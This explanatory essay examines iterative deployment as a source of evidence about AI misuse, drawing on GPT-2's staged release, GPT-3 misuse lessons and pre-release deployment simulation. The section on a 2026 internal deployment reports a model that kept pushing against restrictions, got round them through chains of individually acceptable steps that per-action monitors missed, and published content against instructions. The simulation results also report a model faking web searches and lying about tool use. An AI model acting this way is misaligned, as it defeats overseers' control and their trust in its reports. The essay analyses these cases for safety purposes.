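# Iterative deployment as a way to gather evidence about AI misuse

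## What iterative deployment is and the argument for it

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing AI systems in steps and using what developers learn from each step to shape the next. The steps may be separate models, each more capable than the last, or stages in the release of a single model, which is usually called staged release. Each stage has a defined group of users and set of capabilities. The last stage is normally general availability, when anyone eligible can use the system without waiting for the developer to select them.

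OpenAI treats iterative deployment as a principle of its safety work, partly because of the evidence it provides. The argument is that people find ways to abuse a system that its developer did not foresee, and that a developer who starts with a small release can discover these abuses and strengthen the system against them before most people have access. This is an empirical claim with several parts, some of which could be true while others are false.

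Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, such as by having a chatbot write phishing messages. Safeguards make misuse harder or detect it, and include trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans. Harm from a system's own errors or unwanted actions is not misuse, though developers often learn about it in the same way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that the company's pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring based on what it had seen, and then restored limited access. The company counted the episode in favour of iterative deployment, and the process did work as intended. But the failures were the model's own unwanted actions, so the episode is evidence about misuse only by analogy.

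### Four ways to divide a release

In the best-known early example, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four versions over nine months in 2019. Each version had more parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) than the one before (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*).

A developer can also keep the model the same and give more users access over time. It usually starts with trusted testers, the people or organisations it selects for access before everyone else. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reported that in June 2026 the US government, citing security concerns, asked OpenAI to open its model GPT-5.6 to one approved customer at a time.

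A developer who stages a release by feature leaves some functions switched off at first. OpenAI's original interface to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, only accepted queries. Solaiman notes that a developer can later add other functions to such an interface, such as fine-tuning, in which customers train the model further on their own data.

In the remaining form, the developer first offers the model as a hosted service, running on servers it controls, and later publishes the weights, which are the model's trained parameters. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model independently, so the developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. Stability AI planned this sequence for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days into the hosted stage. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues for the same sequence with video generators, because a hosted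 period lets developers watch real use, spot patterns of misuse and repair the model before an open release. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) make the open release conditional on the developer being confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk.

Developers often combine these forms. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign. The code lists staged access as an example of a safety mitigation. Staged access may mean admitting only vetted users at first, widening access based on monitoring, withholding the weights, or several of these at once. According to the European Commission, the chapter containing this example concerns only the small number of providers with the most advanced models.

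### The gradient of release

Solaiman, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, wanted to replace the choice between "open" and "closed" with a gradient of six levels.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Gopher (DeepMind) |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over time | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
| Hosted | Use through an interface on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
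| Cloud-based or API | A connection for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable | The model itself, without some components such as training data | OPT-175B (Meta) |
| Fully open | Every component | BLOOM (BigScience) |

Staged release describes a change over time, unlike the other five levels in this list, which describe what outsiders can access at a given moment. Solaiman classifies each system by its original method of release, which puts GPT-2 at the staged level, but notes that it might count as downloadable today. A staged release is probably easier to think of as movement along the gradient. For example, OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 moved from hosted access to an API after seven months. Developers can separately choose which users get access at the hosted, API or downloadable level.

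While a model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can monitor traffic and can carry out a rollback, which means withdrawing or restricting a system or feature after its release. Once people can download the weights, rollback is no longer possible and misuse becomes hard to track, so the developer has to learn what it can from its own monitoring before then. How long this should take is unsettled. Solaiman describes the time between stages as time for watching malicious actors and researching harms. She finds no standard length for it, but notes that substantial research generally takes weeks or months and sometimes years.

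A stage's level on the gradient also doesn't determine how many people it reaches. A follow-up paper, *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), separates release (what a developer makes available) from access (what people have the money, skill and tools to use). Anyone may download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but the paper estimates that running it locally takes at least $200,000 worth of processors. A closed model with a simple chat window reaches far more people, including would-be attackers with few computer skills. A nominally more open stage can therefore have fewer users, so a developer who wants to know what a stage might reveal has to look at who actually uses the model at that stage.

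### Red teaming and beta testing

Red teaming normally comes before release. The developer invites people to attack the system and report what they manage to make it do. Gipiškis and colleagues estimate that a single exercise can take hundreds of hours from several experts. Unlike red teamers, who attack on request, users in a deployment stage have their own purposes, and that is the reason to give them access when the aim is to learn about misuse.

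The two can overlap, however, as they did with GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made "many changes" to the model before its broader rollout, according to Mint's *Sam Altman reveals OpenAI modified ChatGPT-5.6 after US government testing*. By his account, government testers found problems and OpenAI addressed them. That was red teaming by officials, although it happened during a staged release, and it gives no evidence about what the first customers' use revealed.

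Releasing in steps is also routine for ordinary software. In a canary release, engineers send a small fraction of live traffic to the new version and compare its quality, speed and cost with the old one's. One reason, given in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), is that offline tests cannot fully predict how a system behaves in live use, a problem AI developers would recognise. Beta testing follows a similar pattern with groups of users. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (2026) describes a training tool for emergency call-takers whose makers started with 18 workstations and then gradually expanded the beta to check its stability and usability.

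Iterative deployment aimed at finding misuse differs from an ordinary beta test or canary release in what engineers measure. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that the research literature on canary releases concerns engagement and system metrics. Every session yields a reading of speed or cost, and users have no motive to disguise it. Fraudsters are rare among users and have a strong motive to look ordinary. A developer looking for misuse therefore has to consider its detection rate, the share of actual misuse that it notices, which a normal beta test can ignore. A release labeled "beta" may still count as iterative deployment in this sense if the developer looks for misuse and lets the findings affect the next step.

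### Three reasons for releasing in steps

Developers usually present learning about misuse alongside two other reasons for iterative deployment, which are that society needs time to adapt and that more people should enjoy the benefits.

All three appear in OpenAI's 2023 statements. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company wrote that it wanted to deploy less powerful versions of the technology first, to avoid situations with only one chance to get things right. (OpenAI uses AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) A gradual transition would also give people and institutions time to understand the technology and regulate it, and wider access would bring more benefits and more research. *Our approach to AI safety*, published in April 2023, is more specific about misuse. It says that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab"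 and that research and testing cannot predict all the ways people will abuse a system. OpenAI would therefore release new systems gradually, with safeguards, to a widening group. It would also serve its most capable models through its own services, where it could monitor misuse and act on it. The same statement mentions society's need to adjust and the benefits of the technology, though it presents the benefits more as the reason to release at all than as a reason to release slowly.

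By 2025 OpenAI had put the three reasons together in one sentence. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it said it had adopted iterative deployment to understand safety and misuse better, give society time to adapt, and put the benefits into people's hands. OpenAI based this principle on the assumption that AI progress is gradual, so that it can learn something from each system about the next, and attributed its caution over GPT-2 to an older, different view. OpenAI seems to have revised the passage about GPT-2. A version quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* says the company "didn't release" the model, while the later text says it "initially didn't release" it, which fits the history better.

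In its 2025 statement, OpenAI acknowledges that insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones, and it foresees models so risky that it might restrict them to trusted users or constrained environments. It defines misuse broadly, as uses that violate laws and democratic values, including censorship and surveillance as well as scams. OpenAI has since put more weight on conditions that developers must meet before advancing. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that, in a November 2026 essay, the company proposed requiring developers to show sufficient safeguards before they pass successive capability thresholds.

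The three reasons can favor different kinds of release. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, treat spreading benefits and gathering feedback as distinct goals, and give the example of an AI tool for drug discovery. Few people need such a tool, and others could repurpose it to find new toxins. A small group could use it under controls, and everyone else could benefit from the medicines without access to the tool. Society can hardly adapt, however, to a capability that only a handful of undisclosed testers have seen. Evidence that a release helped the public adapt, or that millions found it useful, does not show that the developer learned about misuse safely.

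### The argument in six premises

The claim about misuse works as an argument only if each of the following holds.

1. Real use reveals misuse that testing before release misses.
2. A limited stage is large and varied enough to reveal that misuse, and the developer can detect it.
3. Harm done during a stage is small, and the developer can stop it.
4. Others do not release the same capability before the developer can use the lesson.
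5. The developer would change or stop the release if the evidence called for it.
6. Exposing people to the risk is permissible.

These premises imply that a developer can learn about misuse safely, and make good use of the knowledge, by releasing a system in stages. If any premise fails, the conclusion no longer follows, though a staged release might still be worth having because it helps people adapt or benefits them. A premise can also hold for one capability and fail for another.

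The argument for iterative deployment depends on real use revealing things that testers could not have found. If it doesn't, the developer should keep testing instead, because each stage of deployment would expose outsiders to risk without teaching the developer anything new. OpenAI has long maintained that real use does reveal such things. Looking back on two years of providing access to GPT-3 and later models, starting in June 2020, it wrote that it could not have gained its insights into abuse without real-world deployment.

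When a release stage is too small, too uniform or too poorly monitored, the developer sees no misuse and can't tell whether none occurred or it went unnoticed. The developer may then widen the release with more confidence but no better evidence to justify it.

If a stage causes large or permanent harm, developers learn from it only after the damage is done. The argument therefore depends on being able to roll back a release. Gipiškis and colleagues observe that when selected deployers reach a model through a hosted service, the developer can update or shut down every copy with little disruption, and that a flaw may do less harm than it would have in a more capable version. Limiting harm can conflict with learning from a stage, since a larger and more varied group of users tends to reveal more but also to put more people at risk.

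The premise about other developers depends on lead time, the time before a comparable capability is available from someone else. Lead time can be very short. Seger and colleagues report that when Google Research withheld the code for a technique that cloned artistic styles, one person reproduced the technique in 11 days. If lead time runs out before the developer has learned and responded, people who intend harm can turn to the unrestricted alternative. The developer can still improve its own product, but doing so prevents less harm.

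If a developer would proceed to the next stage whatever it found, the stages are only a schedule. The clearest way to show that the findings matter is to set a stopping rule, a condition fixed in advance under which the next stage does not open. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of upsides and downsides shifted, but it named no threshold. Signatories of the European code make a firmer commitment. In the text that Zacherl reproduces, they agree to set out in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable, usually with measurable tiers, and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if they judge its risk unacceptable.

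The premise about permission is a moral one, and it could be false even if the other five are true. Some people who bear the risk of a deployment stage never opened an account, such as someone who receives a scam message. OpenAI said in 2023 that everyone affected by the technology should have a significant say in how it develops. If it is wrong to expose people to the risk on the terms they actually face, the developer has still learned something real, but in a way it was not entitled to.

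## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The company had trained the model only to predict the next word of a text, using 40 gigabytes of writing from 8 million web pages, and it could continue almost any opening with several coherent paragraphs, though not reliably. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said that users needed a few tries to get a good sample, that about half the samples were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and that the model sometimes described fires burning under water.

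OpenAI thought people might use a model like GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. People could already do all of this by hand, but OpenAI was concerned that GPT-2 would make it much cheaper. It therefore published only a small version with 124 million parameters, along with a paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the full model with 1.5 billion parameters, the training data, and the training code.

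At that point OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It first described a staged release in May, when it published the next model. MIT Technology Review called this a revision of the company's earlier stance.

| Month (2019) | Model published | Share of full size | What else OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124M | 8% | Paper and code for generating text |
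| May | 355M | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes; the two larger models, for selected partners only |
| August | 774M | 50% | Technical report and a model agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| November | 1.5B | 100% | A detector for GPT-2's text |

(OpenAI's early posts give the sizes of the two smallest models as 117 and 345 million parameters, but these are the same models.)

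### How OpenAI looked for misuse

OpenAI published the weights of each model, so it received no usage data from downloaded copies. It therefore looked for misuse mainly by reading public online forums, including those where people organise harassment and disinformation campaigns.

OpenAI sorted the people it was worried about into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier had few skills and resources, and might be ideologically motivated or just curious. Those in the middle tier could program moderately well and build a malicious product, such as a tool for web spam. The top tier consisted of advanced persistent threats, the security term for highly skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those that work for a state. Reading forums is a sensible way to follow the two lower tiers, whose members often discuss their plans openly, but OpenAI acknowledged that it is a poor way to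 follow the top tier.

OpenAI found no direct misuse of GPT-2, though some forum users talked about misusing it. They discussed operations that send huge numbers of messages for a small return on each, like spam and phishing, but OpenAI saw no code, documentation or actual cases. These users seemed to know little about machine learning, and they had mostly lost interest by the May release. OpenAI attributed their interest to press coverage of the February announcement. If that's right, the announcement prompted some of the talk that OpenAI then recorded.

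Legitimate uses were much easier to see than misuse, because developers advertise their products and fraudsters do not. By August, as OpenAI noted in its six-month update, Adam King had launched Talk to Transformer, a website where anyone could try the published models, and DeepTabNine had built a tool on GPT-2 that completes programmers' code. OpenAI seems to have understood that some uses would be hidden, since its explanation of the May decision listed "expert-informed inferences about unobservable uses" alongside the evidence of use it could observe.

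### What the research partners found

OpenAI also gave four research organisations access to both the 774M model and the full model, which was still unreleased:

- Cornell University studied how readily people believe disinformation that a language model has written.
- The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how terrorists and extremists might use GPT-2 online.
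- The University of Oregon developed "bias probes", tests for biases in the model.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning on a specialised subject, and whether a detector for one language model would work on another.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain ran the Cornell surveys. In the first, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. To imitate a modern disinformation operation, the researchers had a person generate the samples and periodically select some to show to readers. Readers would probably have found GPT-2's output less credible without this human selection.

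In August, OpenAI said that the Cornell team's first survey, along with similar research elsewhere, had made it more cautious about releasing language models in general. The team later asked people to rate text from three of the models for credibility on a ten-point scale. The 355M model scored 6.07, the 774M model 6.72 and the 1.5B model 6.91. In November, OpenAI said that these scores made it more inclined to release the 1.5B model, because the gain over the 774M model seemed low.

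The November reasoning is fair but incomplete. Anyone who wanted to deceive readers could already download the 774M model, which would have served them nearly as well. But the comparison depends on what the developer has already released, and the larger increase, from 6.07 to 6.72, was between two models that were already public. A developer that only compares each stage with the previous one could approve a series of small increases whose total it would have refused at the start.

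The Middlebury team fine-tuned GPT-2 models on material from four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could generate synthetic propaganda for each. This showed that an extremist group could adapt GPT-2 for its own purposes, but not that any group had done so. The team also found that automatic detectors identified the synthetic propaganda with low accuracy, although a detector's output could still give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was generating text.

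Detection mattered for monitoring as well, because a moderator can't tell just by reading a suspicious post whether GPT-2 wrote it. OpenAI built a detector that identified about 95% of the 1.5B model's text, but said this was not accurate enough to use alone. Suppose GPT-2 wrote one in every thousand posts on a website, and the detector classified 95% of both human and synthetic posts correctly. Out of a million posts, it would flag 950 synthetic ones and almost 50,000 human ones. With 99.9% accuracy, it would flag 999 of each, so half the flags would still be wrong. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system would need to be between 99.9% and 99.99% accurate. It also found that fine-tuning a model made its text harder to detect, and the Middlebury team expected extremists to fine-tune.

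Most of the useful evidence about GPT-2 thus came from these partners rather than from the public stages. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI believed both the staged release and the partnerships had helped it anticipate malicious uses. But the Cornell and Middlebury studies were experiments that researchers ran on the models, and OpenAI could in principle have commissioned them without publishing anything. They are closer to testing before release than to learning from real use, so they provide little evidence that real use reveals misuse that such testing misses.

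### What finding no misuse could show

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The strength of this evidence depends on OpenAI's detection rate. If OpenAI had a chance *d* of noticing each of *n* independent cases, the probability of noticing none of them was (1 − *d*)ⁿ. If there had been 50 cases and the detection rate was 10%, OpenAI would have had about a 0.5% chance of missing them all, so finding nothing would be good evidence that there weren't 50 cases. With a detection rate of 1%, that chance would have been about 61%, and finding nothing would be very weak evidence.

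These figures are illustrative, because OpenAI had no independent count of misuse from which to measure its detection rate for GPT-2. But the rate must have varied a great deal between the tiers. Amateurs who boast on forums are fairly easy to notice, so the lack of observed misuse there is evidence that few of them were doing anything serious with GPT-2. A competent spam business or an intelligence service would have left almost nothing for OpenAI to find, so the monitoring provides little evidence about either. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats.

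Quite possibly, nobody misused GPT-2 on any significant scale. The model was erratic, and paying a person to write propaganda or spam would often have been easier. But this argument depends on the model's quality, and OpenAI could have made the same argument without the monitoring.

The downloadable weights also limited what OpenAI could do about any misuse it found. It could hold back the models it had not yet published, but it could not roll back the ones people had downloaded. So thezvi, who broadly supports iterative deployment, is only partly right when he defends the handling of GPT-2 by saying that it let OpenAI test the fear of misuse while it could still turn the model off. He himself separates open iterative deployment, which includes GPT-2's stages, from closed, and says that a developer can responsibly move much faster when deployment is closed because it has better options if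 something goes wrong.

### Staging by size

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by size, so the public always had a weaker model than the one OpenAI was deciding whether to release. This limited the risk of each stage. In May, OpenAI judged that the 355M model had a higher risk of misuse than the 124M model but a substantially lower one than the 1.5B model.

The same weakness made the stages less informative. OpenAI thought that people would be more likely to misuse text generators as their output became more reliable and coherent. If it was right, and a model is hardly worth misusing until its text reaches a certain quality, then OpenAI should have expected to see no misuse of a model below that quality, whether or not the next one was dangerous.

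Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, discussing OpenAI's general approach in Nolan (2025), *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, says that iterative deployment works best when a developer deploys very often and changes little each time. OpenAI increased the size of the released GPT-2 model three times in nine months, at least doubling the number of parameters each time. The last increase made little difference to readers, according to the Cornell scores, but OpenAI learned this from its partners' work with the full model and could not have learned it by watching how people used the 774M version.

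Any real misuse of the 1.5B model could be discovered only after its release in November, when OpenAI had no later stage to hold back. Lessons from that misuse could help only with OpenAI's next model.

### The criticism of 2019

Many researchers disliked the February decision. Some thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI made the reaction worse by giving a number of news outlets limited access to a demonstration version while withholding the full model from everyone else, as Nolan recounts. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an open letter in the online AI magazine The Gradient, complained of a flurry of coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but criticised it for hinting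 at dangers without backing them up.

Critics also raised the matter of openness. AI researchers expect each other to publish their models and code, and *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, which includes GPT-2 as a case, describes this sharing as part of how the field functions. A group that withholds its model makes it harder for others to check its results or build on them. Critics were not always confident in their case, however. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a post on the website of the teaching group fast.ai, set out reasons for releasing the model because its author felt that this side had received too little serious thought, but it declined to say whether OpenAI should have released it.

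The Gradient also published a reply to its own open letter. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* addresses the comparison with Photoshop, which had let people fake images for years without disaster. It argues that faking media had never been so easy, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. It says researchers have to consider, before publishing a model, how others might misuse it, even if that slows some of them down.

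The complaint about missing evidence was justified in February, when OpenAI had a list of imagined misuses and a few demonstrations, such as a version of GPT-2 that wrote product reviews with a chosen star rating. By November, the Cornell and Middlebury studies had given some support to the fears about fake news and propaganda, so the delay did produce better evidence about what GPT-2 *could* do if misused. OpenAI never produced comparable evidence about spam, phishing or impersonation. The press access fits the critics' account of the publicity, but it also fits OpenAI's stated wish to start a debate about publication norms, and I know of no way to determine OpenAI's motive from the outside.

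Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February announcement, later became more sceptical of such forecasts. In a 2024 retrospective quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Clark says it is hard to know when an imagined risk will arrive, at what scale and how severely. He considered this a serious problem for anyone who uses such risks to justify present policy.

### The dispute of 2025

In a 2025 statement, OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to an older view of AI progress. On that view, AGI would arrive in a sudden leap, and developers could only practise for it by treating present systems more carefully than they seemed to need. thezvi quotes the statement as describing this caution as "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. OpenAI's current version uses the phrase "outsized caution", which means nearly the same thing.

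Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had taken part in the GPT-2 decisions, publicly accused the company of rewriting history, according to Nolan. He said the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it. He said OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared what it learned at each step, that many security experts had thanked it for its caution, and that none of this depended on a belief that AGI would arrive suddenly.

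The documents of 2019 mostly support Brundage. The misuses OpenAI listed, such as spam and fake news, were ordinary and did not require a sudden leap in AI. From May onwards, OpenAI released progressively larger models and reported what it had learned. It chose to finish the sequence in November even though other developers had already released larger models. Brundage's account fits February less well, since OpenAI had not yet committed to releasing anything more.

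OpenAI's version has some merit, since the company did treat GPT-2 partly as practice. In February it called its decision an experiment and expected its safety concerns to grow over time. In November it hoped the full sequence of releases would serve as a test case for developers of more powerful models. But practising for stronger models makes just as much sense if progress is gradual, so this doesn't show that OpenAI was expecting a leap.

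Brundage was more worried about what the new account implied for later models. He thought it set up a burden of proof under which a company keeps releasing models unless there is overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. GPT-2 is a weak precedent for such a rule, because the main evidence that the caution was excessive is that nobody saw much misuse, and OpenAI could not see misuse by the most capable actors it had worried about.

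## What real use shows that testing before release misses

OpenAI learned little about real misuse from GPT-2, because people ran downloaded copies that the company could not monitor. It could monitor how customers used GPT-3, which it offered from June 2020 through an API on its own servers, at first as a private beta with a waiting list. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes the results and is the strongest early evidence that real use reveals misuse that testing misses.

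### What OpenAI learned from GPT-3

OpenAI had expected influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. It thought people might use GPT-3 to write misleading political content and Codex, its programming model, to write malware. It designed its usage rules and detection around such risks. By March 2022 it had stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than it had expected, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

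OpenAI had included spam among its fears about GPT-2 in 2019. The company says it failed to anticipate some of the misuse and underestimated how much there would be of other kinds. Spam presumably belongs to the second group. Testing GPT-3 for longer would not have corrected that mistake, because a tester could have established in an afternoon that the model could write advertisements for pills, but not how many people would use it to write them.

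OpenAI redirected its detection towards the misuse it was actually seeing. It had been slow to handle some cases because it had no clear policy on them, and it says it got better at revising its policies.

OpenAI also changed its mind about the length of outputs. It had capped the amount of text GPT-3 could return because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. In a pilot of longer outputs with a small number of customers, it found that the caps had little effect on policy violations. OpenAI came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content could be the greater risk, and it shifted its emphasis away from long text. Testers would have struggled to discover this before release because they had no data on how often customers broke the rules.

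The third change was to the tools for recognising harmful text. OpenAI found that academic benchmarks often used prompts unlike those of real users, and left out some kinds of output that tended to accompany misuse, such as erotic content. It therefore built its own classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), and also used them to filter the training data for later models.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI built a classifier to detect harmful text. Models trained on public datasets performed badly on real traffic, where texts were usually much longer. Harmful content was also rare. Only 0.017% of sampled prompts contained hateful threats, so finding 100 of them by random sampling would mean reading almost 600,000 prompts. Instead, the team ran its latest classifier on a large random batch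 of real traffic. Human labellers then checked a mixture of random texts, texts the classifier scored as harmful, and texts it was unsure about. The team retrained the classifier on these labels and repeated the process. In the rare categories, this captured up to 22 times as many harmful samples as random sampling. The team also used artificial examples written by GPT-3 to get started, and added more for categories that stayed rare.

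A serious weakness of OpenAI's account of these lessons is that it gives no rates. Markov and colleagues give rates for some kinds of harmful text, but their categories don't include spam or influence operations. The "hundreds of actors" OpenAI reports are only those it caught, and the number who tried is unknown. Bulk spam is probably easier to notice than careful propaganda, so the surprising mix of misuse may partly reflect what OpenAI was able to detect.

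The fear of influence operations also looks premature rather than mistaken. What OpenAI learned about the users of GPT-3 in 2022 was a poor guide to how people would use later models. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for a Russian operation. OpenAI rated the operation's impact at five on a six-level scale, higher than any other it had disrupted.

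### Why testers miss misuse

Testers can only try the kinds of misuse they think of. A red teamer worried about propaganda will try to make the model write propaganda. But the Russian operation mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports, according to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*. CNA reports that the operators also asked for help finding incidents they could falsely claim credit for. Few testers would think of that, and a model that writes a progress report on request has not obviously failed a test.

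Misusers also have different motives from testers. A red teamer succeeds by getting the model to do something it should refuse, while a fraudster wants money and does better with requests that look innocent. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* includes cases of romance scams and fake legal services, which rely heavily on affectionate messages and formal letters.

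*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) gives an example of how hard such requests are to recognise. OpenAI had AI models search past conversations for users whose mood got worse, which can be a sign that ChatGPT has served them badly. The models flagged one in which a user wanted help rewriting a plea for a gift card. ChatGPT had earlier cautioned against asking for money, but then wrote the message. Romance scammers often make such requests, though this user may not have been one. Sheahan calls the case "a fortunate catch", since the search picked up the user's distress and was not looking for fraud. OpenAI could only have found this case in real use, and could easily have missed it there too.

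People combine an AI system with other tools. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) split harmful tasks into parts. They gave difficult but innocent parts to a strong model with good safeguards, and easy but malicious parts to a weaker model that would comply. This produced hacking scripts, explicit images and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than using either model alone. A developer who tested only the strong model could have found nothing wrong with it.

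OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly finding people who used several models, such as a Russian operation that had ChatGPT write prompts for video generators. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to refine phishing automation meant to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes combining AI with websites and social media accounts as typical.

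These cases support the case for learning from real use less than they seem to. Jones and colleagues showed in experiments that models could be combined for misuse more than a year before OpenAI reported the trend, and they recommended that red teams test models together. OpenAI's principal investigator, Ben Nimmo, told Axios that the company mostly saw people improving existing tactics rather than inventing new ones. If so, a developer could learn about much of this misuse before release by hiring people who know how fraud and propaganda work, though these experts would be less able to say how common each kind would be.

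Watching a deployed model also reveals only part of a scheme. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a website of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" favorable to Russia. OpenAI's investigators had to look well beyond ChatGPT to understand the purpose of the posts.

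### The internal deployment of 2026

OpenAI paused its long-running model after limited internal use, and has described what its evaluations missed. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. OpenAI's safety controls also checked actions one at a time, so they could miss a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved.

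Before restoring access, OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Several weeks after restoring access, it reported no serious circumvention.

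All of this concerns the model's own actions, not misuse. The users were inside OpenAI and presumably had no wish to cause harm, so the deployment was a poor way to find out what malicious users would do. It does support the more general claim that evaluations never perfectly match the conditions of use. The model openly described to its user how it was getting around a restriction, whereas fraudsters don't usually tell the company whose model they are using what they are doing. thezvi says developers have been "absurdly lucky" to receive warnings like the one this model gave.

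The episode is also less clear as evidence against testing than OpenAI suggests. One of OpenAI's main examples occurred during an internal evaluation, and its remedies included longer and more realistic tests, which might have found some of the failures earlier if OpenAI had started with them. The internal stage was also not fully contained, because the model published something against its instructions and outsiders had used it before OpenAI took it down. The evaluation organisation METR had already argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing a model before public release is not an adequate way to manage its risks.

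thezvi's main complaint is that OpenAI restored access without removing the model's inclination to get around restrictions. In his view, iteration works when a developer uses it to find the underlying problem, and is dangerous when the developer just patches each new symptom. This seems right for misuse as well. A developer who bans one group of scammers has learned less than one who works out why its monitoring missed them for so long.

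### Replaying conversations before release

OpenAI has also tried to predict, before release, what a deployment will reveal. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Deployment Simulation. The researchers take a random sample of real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour. Another AI model then grades the replies for known kinds, and the share of replies in each category is the forecast for the new model. After release, the team grades real conversations in the same way and compares the rates with the forecast.

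The team studied about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories, 11 for disallowed content and nine mostly for dishonesty, such as lying about tool use. The table shows five of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
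| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The two forecasts about help with wrongdoing, which come closest to misuse, were very accurate. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. It was 21 times as common as the team had predicted.

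The team compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models in only 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the existing tests did so in seven (54%).

A simpler alternative is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. The simulation did not significantly beat this assumption across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4. It did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed most, but a developer does not know in advance which those will be. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published a month before the paper, gives a more favorable account. It reports a median error of 1.5 times and describes the GPT-5.4 predictions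 as registered in advance. According to Williams and colleagues, the team revised those predictions after the release but before any of its members had looked at the results. The predictions filed before the release did not significantly beat either alternative.

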